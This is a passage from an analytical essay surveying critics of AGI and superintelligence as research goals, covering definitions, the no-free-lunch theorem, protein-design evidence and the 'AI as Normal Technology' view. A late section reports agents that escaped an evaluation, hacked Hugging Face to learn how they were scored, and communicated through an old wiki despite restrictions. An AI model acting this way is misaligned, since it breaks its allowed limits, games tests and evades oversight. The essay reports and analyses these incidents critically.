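They also consider keeping AGI as the north star but defining it better. They concede that they can't rule out a definition that avoids the traps, but they give three reasons for preferring their own position. First, people usually want AGI as a goal because it is a single, unifying vision, which conflicts with having specific and plural goals. Second, the term has so much cultural baggage that even a careful definition would not stop people from attaching utopias and disasters to it, often to support a request for power or resources. Third, if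 the field must have one overarching goal, they want it to be "the support and benefit of human beings".

This last proposal is hard to reconcile with their first recommendation. "Benefit" is at least as vague as "intelligence", people disagree about it for many of the same reasons, and nobody could design an experiment around it without first choosing a narrower goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would answer that there are established ways to find out whether a product meets its users' needs, and that democratic argument about the common good is valuable in itself. Both points are reasonable, but they amount to saying that a broad goal can be useful if people keep refining it, and a defender of AGI could make the same argument for general intelligence.

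### Whether intelligence has a scale

The word "superintelligence" also suggests a line with humans at one point and machines moving past them. The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks there is no such line. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) says technical people tend to picture intelligence like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end and a genius at the loud end, which makes it easy to imagine turning up the volume. But nobody can correctly rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at most other things. Kelly compares this picture to the old idea of evolution as a ladder. Bacteria are as highly evolved as humans, because every living species has three billion years of successful reproduction behind it.

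He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a "meaningless concept". Calculators already beat people at arithmetic, and future machines will think in ways that no animal does, but he would call them "extra-human", not superhuman. He also argues that no engineer can optimise everything at once, so a mind built to do many jobs will do them tolerably and none of them best. Machines together surpass human bodies at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He also warns against "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back, and points out that experiments on living cells take months or years however clever the experimenter is.

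In Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ed Felten replied with a baseball example. Playing centre field requires running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at each of these, so it is meaningful to call them better centre fielders. Multiple dimensions prevent a ranking only when each side leads on some of them. A reader objected in the comments that people understand the component skills of baseball much better than those of intelligence. This makes it harder to measure whether a machine has overtaken people, but it doesn't make the claim meaningless.

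Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. Like Felten's claim, this definition doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, so Kelly's argument about meaning doesn't apply to it. Kelly's argument about trade-offs might apply, but it is a prediction about what engineers can build, and they could prove it wrong.

### Whether people are general

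Trade-offs are also central to *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). Co-author Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and long a leading AI researcher at Meta, put the point more bluntly on a podcast in late 2025, reportedly calling general intelligence "complete BS" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*).

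Goldfeder and colleagues begin with people, the usual model of generality. Evolution equipped humans to survive in the physical world, and humans find it hard to notice what they can't do. One clue is Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with things people find easy, such as walking, and do well at things people find hard, such as chess. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best chess player ever, but he is good only by human standards, since a programmer can now write software that beats him without much difficulty. LeCun's explanation is that people don't have enough memory to search through many possible sequences of moves.

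Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". A universally intelligent agent would act well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis makes the weaker claim that the brain's architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and large AI models both approximate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, in this respect. He accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning. He also finds it amazing that a brain evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, let alone the Boeing 747.

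Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have unlimited time and memory, and that in practice they handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". This is true. Hassabis's criterion also doesn't separate intelligent systems from others, because even a cheap laptop could compute anything computable with enough time and memory.

But generality ordinarily means breadth, and the chess example doesn't show that people lack it. Carlsen learned to play chess, but also to talk, read and find his way around a strange city. The program that beats him can only play chess. A person is more general than a chess program even if both are helpless at nearly all the problems a mathematician could define.

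### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues propose three tests for any definition of the field's goal. The goal must be feasible, at least in theory. The definition must be consistent, so a goal described as general has to be general. It must also be assessable, with a metric that researchers can use to track progress and help them choose what to work on next.

They classify existing definitions of AGI by whether the system must be able to do tasks straight away or only to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They consider "anything at all" infeasible. They argue that definitions limited to human or economically valuable tasks are inconsistent, because those tasks are a small and peculiar selection. They also argue that it is hard to test whether a system meets a definition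 based on doing tasks, because testers would need an endlessly growing list of benchmarks.

They fault OpenAI's definition twice in their table, once for consistency and once because nobody could assess it, although one of the two entries wrongly credits it to Morris and colleagues. They like the definition by François Chollet, who created the ARC visual puzzles, best. Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew. They still mark him down for consistency, because he calls human cognition "general" while admitting that it is so only "in a limited sense".

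The consistency test is mostly about vocabulary. "A system that matches an educated adult at cognitive tasks" describes the same target whether or not anyone calls it general. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that semantics matter a great deal when naming a whole field's goal, because people who think humans are general will be content to imitate humans. If so, that is a reason to change the label and perhaps to aim higher. They rely on a theorem for their claim that generality is unattainable.

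### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem for optimisation in 1997, and Wolpert had already proved a version for learning from examples. In the learning version, if every possible way of labelling the examples is equally likely, all learners have the same average accuracy on examples they haven't seen.

An example with three emails, A, B and C, is enough to show why. Each email has the label 1 if it is spam and 0 if it isn't. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. A "copier" guesses that C has the same label as B, and a "contrarian" guesses the opposite.

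| Labels of A, B, C | Copier's guess for C | Contrarian's guess for C |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, right | 1, wrong |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, wrong | 1, right |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1, wrong | 0, right |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1, right | 0, wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, right | 1, wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0, wrong | 1, right |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, wrong | 0, right |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, right | 0, wrong |

Each learner is right in four cases out of eight, and no other method would do better. Whatever labels the learner sees for A and B, exactly two rows fit them, one in which C is spam and one in which it isn't. The two rows are equally likely, so any guess about C has a 50% chance of being right.

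The result depends entirely on the rows being equally likely. If they were, the past would be no guide to the future, thousands of sunrises would give no reason to expect another, and doctors, squirrels and protein specialists would all do no better than chance. But the actual world has regularities, and a learner that exploits common ones can do better than its rivals across many kinds of problem.

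Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence builds in an assumption of this kind. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, which could be a person or a program, and Υ(π) is its intelligence score. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

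We can apply this to the emails by treating each row of the table as an environment that gives a reward of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. For this example, we assume made-up description lengths of 2 bits for each of the two uniform rows, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, and 4 bits for each of the other six. The uniform rows then have a weight of 1/4 each and the others 1/16 each. The copier is right in both uniform rows and two of the others, so it scores 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16, or 0.625. The contrarian is right only in four of the non-uniform rows, so it scores 4/16, or 0.25. Neither learner has changed, but the copier now does much better because simple patterns have become more likely than irregular ones.

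The theorem therefore rules out a learner that beats all others in every mathematically possible world, which few laboratories are trying to build. It is compatible with a learner that is good at most of the problems people actually face. It doesn't favour specialists, since a specialist also averages 50% when every labelling is equally likely.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each one approaches zero. They present this as a restatement of the theorem, but it is a separate argument. It assumes that every task needs its own share, but tasks overlap, and someone who learns algebra for physics can use it in accounting. Goldfeder and colleagues accept elsewhere that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure.

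They also classify Legg and Hutter's measure as infeasible, arguing that no finite system could do well in so many environments. This is doubtful because the weights add up to no more than 1, so some finite collection of environments accounts for nearly all of the total. A finite agent could in principle come close to the best possible score, though it might have to be enormous. A more serious problem is that nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter acknowledged practical obstacles to turning the measure into a test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' complaint about hidden values also applies, since the formula gives weight to a simple environment whether or not anyone cares what happens in it.

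### Whether specialists win at protein design

Without the theorem, the case for specialists depends on evidence about real tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues take some of this evidence from biology, where an organism with traits suited to many environments rarely has the ideal traits for any one of them. They also cite negative transfer in machine learning, where training a system on one task makes it worse at another because the two compete for the same capacity. Their main success story is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which made dramatic gains by concentrating on a single problem. They argue that people should use different AI systems for tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry.

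Nine months after their paper, in November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could do a closely related job, designing protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets, and specialist models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each target. These figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), which compares them with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist model.

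A second experiment involved redesigning the sequences of existing proteins. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins), 128 (70%) bound, as did 179 (66%) of 272 redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies. These rates are much higher, but redesigning part of a protein that already binds is easier than inventing a new one.

OpenAI also ran a computer-based comparison on MotifBench, a benchmark for designing proteins around specified structural features. According to 凤凰网科技, an internal OpenAI model's designs met both criteria 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

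These results count against the slogan, because a system that also writes essays and software beat a well-known protein specialist on the specialist's own kind of problem. They are weaker evidence against the more careful claim that the best specialist beats the best generalist. GPT-6.2 needed specialist help in the first experiment, and its success rate there was lower than RFdiffusion's published rate, though the two figures come from different experiments. RFdiffusion was also no longer the best specialist. UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) announced an open-source protein-design model in October that surpasses its predecessors.

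*Calpha* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also provides new evidence of the trade-off. The researchers trained a general language model to produce protein structures, and its accuracy on 350 questions from a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, or about 25 more wrong answers. The drop is consistent with negative transfer, but a single training run can't show that it was unavoidable.

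Calpha also shows how hard it would be to refute Goldfeder and colleagues. Its language model emits a signal that calls up a separate component, already trained on structures, to draw the protein. Goldfeder and colleagues concede that a generalist might match a specialist if it "internally recovers specialization" through dedicated parts or by routing tasks to different parts of the network. Many large models already work this way. With that exception, their claim is compatible with one system that does everything well, if it has suitable parts inside, and a laboratory pursuing AGI could accept the claim without changing its plans.

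### Learning speed as the target

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI, as the goal. An SAI system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. They expect SAI to need self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and a world model, an internal representation it can use to predict and plan. They doubt that today's language models are enough, partly because LeCun thinks the models' errors compound as their outputs get longer. They favour systems made of several specialised modules.

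LeCun has since repeated this emphasis on learning. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he cites a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." Measuring learning avoids a problem with fixed tests, where a system can do well on familiar tasks but fail at a new one.

But the new target also has problems. Learning speed depends on what a system already knows. A program trained on thousands of board games would learn another one quickly, and a tester would have to decide whether that showed adaptability or preparation. Chollet's definition corrects for prior knowledge and experience, while SAI's metric, as stated, is speed alone. Testers would also have to choose which new tasks to time, so they would still need a list of benchmarks. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open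 what makes a task useful. They name social agreement and economic value as two possibilities, but OpenAI's critics object to using economic value this way.

SAI is also more ambitious than most versions of AGI, because it means being able to surpass people at anything they do, not just match them. Once it had learned enough tasks, such a system would be hard to tell apart from superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore offer little support for the view that the field should stop trying to exceed human intelligence. They object to the idea that a machine should be able to do everything at once and to using people as the standard.

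### Better definitions

Two groups have kept the term AGI and tried to define it. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues separate how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do. An Emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person. A Competent one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert the 90th and a Virtuoso the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version, and superintelligence is the general version of the Superhuman level. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated AlphaFold as Superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as Emerging but general.

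This scheme addresses several of the complaints. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived can check whether they mean the Emerging or the Expert level. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit the scheme with separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks. They also think society-wide standards modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars could bring value judgments into the open. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the scheme as infeasible, but the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to it, because Morris and colleagues ask for a wide range of cognitive tasks, not every computable one. A more practical gap is that Morris and colleagues left the choice of test tasks to later work.

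Dan Hendrycks and colleagues filled that gap in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which defines AGI as an AI system that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper scores systems on ten areas of cognition, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total. The areas come from a long-established psychological theory of human abilities. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5 a little under 60%. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, so developers could see a specific ability it lacked. The paper's 33 authors include Brynjolfsson, who warns against imitating humans, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, so people with very different views of the technology could agree on the definition.

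Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is about as assessable as anyone could ask. It isn't neutral, because equal weights are a choice, and a designer who cared mainly about science would give reasoning more than a tenth of the weight. Tests designed for people may also mislead when a machine takes them, since machines often have one ability without the others that accompany it in people. But researchers can debate and correct these faults in the measurement, and they don't show that the goal is too unclear to pursue.

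The word "AGI" remains unclear on its own. A system that never stored a new memory could score at most 90% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, yet it might still outperform people at most economically valuable work and so meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. A laboratory that says it is building AGI therefore tells the public very little unless it names a definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would add that the public will hear promises and threats in the word however it is defined. They may be right, but a laboratory could stop using the word and still build the same systems.

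## Critics who see AI as an ordinary, if powerful, technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even if a laboratory built a system that met one of these definitions, life outside the laboratory would go on much as before for years. They don't expect AI to stall, but they compare it to electricity and the internet, which took several decades to change most of the economy. They also think that both utopian and dystopian predictions wrongly treat AI as something like a separate species.

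They use the word "normal" in three ways. As a description, it means that today's AI is a tool under human control. As a prediction, it means that AI will spread and take effect much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. As a prescription, it means that people should treat AI as a tool and keep control of it, which they think requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They reject technological determinism, the idea that technology determines how society will change, so they expect AI to be normal partly because people will make it so. This makes their view harder to test, because if governments and companies handed control to AI systems, the prediction would fail but the advice might still have been good.

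The word "normal" has also misled readers. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan foresees systems to which a chief executive could hand over most big decisions, and objects that such systems would hardly be normal. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they never meant "mundane" or "predictable". They would have preferred the title "AI as Technology", but feared that it would not convey their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence.

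### From a new model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on diffusion theory, which separates diffusion from two earlier steps, invention and innovation (turning inventions into useful products). A review in Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars recommend one another's work, illustrates this with law firms. A better language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many firms adopt the tool.

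In a World Bank talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan split diffusion into early adoption by individuals and slower adaptation by organisations and legal systems. The table summarises his four stages.

| Stage | Example | Where progress shows | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much users gain | Capable systems are often unreliable |
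| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn |
| Adaptation | Software personalised for each user | Economic indicators | Firms, laws and norms have to change |

Each stage has its own speed limit, and the stages also slow one another down. Narayanan argues that AI systems have already learned most of what they can from the internet and now need to learn by doing, so someone has to put them to work before they can improve. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers needed experience on the road to make the cars safe, but couldn't put many cars on the road until they were safe.

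Benchmarks measure only the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of people taking the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests whether someone can recall and apply legal knowledge, which language models do well. It is a much weaker test of the practical skills lawyers use in their daily work, which are harder to examine.

The number of users can also overstate AI's effect on the economy. Narayanan cites an estimate that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The corresponding gain in labour productivity was between 0.125% and 0.875%, which implies that AI made those hours about a quarter more productive.

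Narayanan gave another example in a conversation with O'Reilly. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users used them on a given day. He took this as proof that habits change more slowly than capabilities. But *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. The obstacle was real, but a product redesign quickly removed much of it, so the example supports the distinction between models and products better than it supports a timescale of decades.

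The slowest stage is adaptation. Narayanan argues that if a company could produce complex business software from a single prompt, it would make no sense to sell thousands of clients the same program and have them adjust their work to it. Developers could instead meet each client, or even each team, and generate software to suit them. But clients would have to work out what they wanted and reorganise around it, which he expects to take decades however fast the models improve.

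### How factories adopted electricity

The standard example of slow adaptation is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, shafts and belts carried power from one large engine to the machines, so owners placed the machines where the shafts could reach them. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor but gained little, because they kept the rest of the factory as it was.

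Electricity's big gains came when factories gave machines their own small motors. Owners could then arrange the floor to suit the work, but to benefit they needed new layouts, skills and business models. The economist DeLong writes in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* that factories took nearly half a century from the invention of the dynamo in the 1870s to reorganise fully. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of the 1990 paper by Paul David that made the example famous, notes that electricity barely showed up in productivity figures two decades after Edison's first power stations. The IMF (2025) describes similar upheavals with steam, which required moving workers into factories, and with computing, which required firms to reshape their administration.

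A more efficient dynamo would not have brought factories the benefits of electricity much sooner, because the dynamo was not the main cause of the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of AI, and that a laboratory racing to improve its models is mostly working on a part of the problem that isn't delaying the benefits. The analogy is imperfect, though, because an AI system may be able to do some of the work of planning a new factory and teaching the staff to run it, which a dynamo could not.

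### Capability, power and superintelligence

Diffusion explains why benefits may come slowly, but not whether a very intelligent machine could take control. On that question, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that capability belongs to the AI system, while people decide how much power to give it. OpenAI's definition of AGI depends on how well systems do people's work, so it describes the state of the world as much as the machine. An AI system can't do everything a medical researcher does unless people allow it to run experiments on patients, however well it scores on tests.

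Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same distinction to humans. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can cross oceans and cure infections because they have inherited tools, knowledge and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, and therefore deny that it could be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people working with its help. This is their main reason for calling superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". The usual picture puts machines and unaided humans on a single scale, even though human ability has never been fixed and tends to rise with technology.

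Their argument shows that comparing AI with unaided people tells us little about who will hold power, but not that superintelligence is an incoherent idea. Bostrom's definition compares a machine's cognitive performance with that of humans, and that comparison still makes sense even though humans also have computers. Counting the machine on the human side can also make the result trivial. A person with a chess program plays better than any unaided grandmaster, but may contribute nothing except moving the pieces. Whether people working with AI remain powerful depends on whether they can understand and overrule what the AI does.

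Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines far surpass people at chess, but they doubt that sheer computing power gives machines a similar advantage in many important tasks. They think there may be little room to improve on the best human writers, and that medical research is often limited by missing knowledge that only experiments can supply. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They also predict that it will not outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

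The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the "AI 2027" scenario, replied that humans evolved on the savanna, where nothing rewarded the best possible forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had misread them, because their claim isn't about biology. They think forecasting requires fairly simple computation and that teams with good training and data can do it nearly as well as possible. They also wrote that advances in AI could improve people's forecasts as well as AI's. That is plausible, but if "trained people" came to include people using the latest AI, the prediction would be much harder to test. The original wording, which gives people only "simple automated tools", is better because AI could clearly prove it wrong.

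### Why they discount both utopia and extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor think the slowest part of the economy would hold back the rest, whereas many hopes for AGI assume that a sufficiently capable system would bring abundance soon after its arrival. Suppose a new drug takes two years of laboratory work and eight years of trials. An AI system that did the laboratory work in an afternoon would cut the total from ten years to eight, and a more capable system would not cut it further unless it also changed how trials work. They point out that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3%. That growth was remarkable because it lasted for decades.

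Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can limit what even a very capable AI system can access, whereas fears of extinction often assume that a capable system would also be powerful. They favor methods from cybersecurity, such as least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. They don't propose that a person approve every action, because that person would end up approving decisions without checking them, or the company would lose out to less careful rivals. They also expect companies to have good commercial reasons not to deploy systems they can't oversee, and want regulation where those reasons are too weak.

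*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* acknowledges that the argument about slow economic effects is separate from the argument about control. AI's economic effects may be slow because companies and laws change slowly, but that does not make AI systems easy to control. Someone could accept the economic argument and still worry that a single system could escape control in a laboratory long before most businesses adopt anything like it.

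### AGI is not a milestone

In May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor applied this reasoning to AGI and argued that it is not a milestone. They compared it with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and it had an immediate effect on the war. They expect AGI to have neither property. Some commentators had just declared OpenAI's o3 model to be AGI while others saw only a marginal improvement, and its release had no obvious effect on the economy.

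If these critics are right, a company's announcement that it has achieved AGI should not change what businesses or governments do. A lead of a few months over China would also matter little if the benefits take decades to spread, and the country that uses AI most effectively would gain more than the one that invents it first. These critics want governments to invest in what makes AI useful, such as training, digitisation, open data and energy infrastructure.

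This is a strong argument against organising policy around the date AGI arrives. It is less persuasive against the research goal, because a goal doesn't need a clear end point or immediate benefits. People pursue medicine even though it will never be complete. Narayanan and Kapoor's better objection to the goal is that, if unreliable products and unprepared organisations are holding back AI's benefits, a field that rewards only higher capability is neglecting much of the work needed to realise them.

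### Resilience instead of prevention

Narayanan and Kapoor call their scenario the median outcome, not a certainty, and they want policies that would work reasonably well even if it turned out to be wrong. They favour resilience, which means improving society's ability to absorb and adapt to harm instead of relying on predicting or preventing all of it. Their proposals include protecting a free press and fair labour markets, gathering better evidence about how criminals use AI, and strengthening defences at the points where attacks happen.

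The main alternative is nonproliferation, which would restrict powerful AI to a few trusted organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would concentrate corporate and government power, which they consider a more likely danger than superintelligence. It could also leave everyone else unprepared, making the shock greater when the technology did spread. They also doubt that training models to refuse harmful requests would solve the problem. Requests often don't reveal why someone wants the information, and giving models extensive access to users' personal data to work this out would create new security risks.

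Resilience suits harms that happen often enough for people to learn from them, but it offers less protection against a first disaster from which nobody recovers. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that drastic restrictions have serious downsides too, especially if AI turns out to be a normal technology, and that such measures should wait for better evidence. People who think a catastrophe is likely and close will not want to wait for that evidence.

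### No middle ground with AI 2027

Two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay, another group released "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and soon become superintelligent. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that readers' frequent attempts to find a position halfway between the two rarely work, because the two sides disagree about how technology affects society and not just about dates. The changes could come very quickly if AI can remove the obstacles to its own use, but better AI won't remove those obstacles if most of them lie outside the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

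The two sides also disagree about which questions are sensible. AI 2027 asks what the world will look like in 2027, and Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will look much like 2025. They decline to give a detailed scenario for 2035 or 2045 because they think people's choices could lead to very different futures. They note that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, made "eerily accurate" predictions about AI technology in 2021, but that his predictions about its social effects mostly were not, as he has conceded. This is good evidence that social effects are hard to predict. It should also make Narayanan and Kapoor more cautious about their own estimate of decades, which is a prediction about social effects.

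Refusing to mix the views at all seems too strict. Someone might reasonably expect AI to transform software within a few years but hospitals only after several decades, because software companies face fewer legal and physical obstacles. The diffusion framework allows for this because it treats each industry's obstacles separately.

### Could AI speed up its own diffusion?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that AGI might solve its own deployment problems by adapting to each organisation and learning on the job. Past rates of diffusion would then be a poor guide, because earlier technologies such as electricity could not help factory owners work out how to use them. If a company could brief an AI system like a new employee, adopting it might require far less reorganisation than adopting a machine tool, and the system could help with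 the rest.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many obstacles have nothing to do with a lack of intelligence. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the consequences of not modernising it are obvious. They also say that earlier technologies have already sped up the parts of many jobs that AI does best, and that regulation and other outside constraints slow down the rest. If both sides in a legal dispute use AI to produce more arguments, they may do more work to reach the same result.

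The reply is convincing for industries in which someone has to grant permission. It is weaker where a new company can build its work around AI and take customers from older firms, because it has no long-serving staff to persuade and no old computer system to replace. The historian of technology Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, finds adoption so far completely normal, even boring, while others cite ChatGPT's 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can try a chatbot in two months, but reorganising an office takes longer.

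### Could AI acquire power for itself?

The distinction between capability and power is reassuring only if people decide how much power a system gets. But some capabilities are ways of gaining power. A system good at hacking can obtain access that nobody gave it, and one good at persuasion might talk someone into granting access.

Events in 2026 made this objection less hypothetical. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was scored. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions. In *Import AI 471*, Jack Clark of Anthropic (2026) wrote that the agents' communication and apparent selflessness had made him much more worried that humans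 would lose a conflict with machines.

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote at length about the incidents in September 2026, and presented their view as a middle ground between those of the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Many safety researchers saw the incidents as an alignment crisis and expected agents to become harder to trust as they learned to hide their reasoning. A year earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that people could control AI without first aligning it, and that doing so didn't seem particularly hard.

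The incidents are difficult to reconcile with the second half of that claim. OpenAI is one of the world's best-resourced AI developers, yet its agents obtained access it had not meant them to have. The first half may still hold. Stricter limits on access might have contained the agents, and breaking into one company is much less than taking over an economy. But people now have to prevent AI systems from taking power as well as decide how much to give them, and prevention becomes harder as the systems get better at finding weaknesses.

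### Could anything prove the view wrong?

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that disappointment with GPT-5 is no reason to agree with them, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to disagree. Their prediction is about the speed of AI's effects, so they think it is compatible with rapid progress in capability. They call their thesis "almost tautological" for people who already share their understanding of how technology spreads, so a critic could fairly ask what it rules out.

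Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform most of the economy and that it will not beat trained humans at forecasting. Either prediction could prove wrong, but economic statistics might show a faster transformation only after it had happened. The two researchers hope to provide earlier warning with their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, which they plan to extend to show when agents become capable enough to have large effects in particular fields.

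They have also become clearer about what would change their minds. In 2025, Narayanan told O'Reilly that even recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better ones, would not be an exception to the usual pattern. They were more cautious in a footnote to the September 2025 guide, conceding that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave self-improvement as an example. He added that he wasn't very worried about it, and that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

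The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute depends on whether AI can eventually do everything a person can do. If so, it could also manage other AI systems, the work Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more people to do. Theahura suggests reaching that point by paying people to record themselves doing each remaining task and training the next model on the recordings.

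Narayanan's answer is partly about what people should accept. He told the researchers in Seoul that letting AI take over their work, instead of setting clear boundaries, would provoke an even stronger political backlash. He hopes for a "co-superintelligence" of humans and AI. Shareholders can keep authority over a chief executive who is more skilled than they are, so people could stay in charge even of AI that managed other AI well. But shareholders don't need to spend their working days supervising the chief executive, so people might keep control of such systems and still have much less work to do than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

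## Critics who say the goal serves its builders and hides present harms

If AI changes the world as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, it is odd that its builders talk so much about superintelligence being close. Another group of critics explains this talk by how it benefits the builders. Not all of these critics think superintelligence is impossible, but most think pursuing it distracts from harm that AI is already doing.

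Arguments like these risk the genetic fallacy, judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. Francis Galton, who founded the eugenics movement, also introduced regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity changes with another. Using regression does not mean endorsing his views on human breeding. Origins do matter when a claim rests on somebody's word. If the main reason to believe a forecast is that a chief executive made it, his financial interest is a good reason to believe it less. But to show that a goal is itself wrong, a critic has to show that it would be harmful or pointless whoever pursued it.

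### What "superhuman" leaves out

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) objects to the word "superhuman". She describes questioning Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who warns of losing control to superhuman AI, at a conference in September 2023. She asked how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. In her view, today's AI systems have no experiences, so a machine that beats people at tasks exceeds only part of what a person is, and calling it superhuman implies that only the tasks matter. She thinks enthusiasts and alarmists both make this mistake, and that it encourages people to value human agency less.

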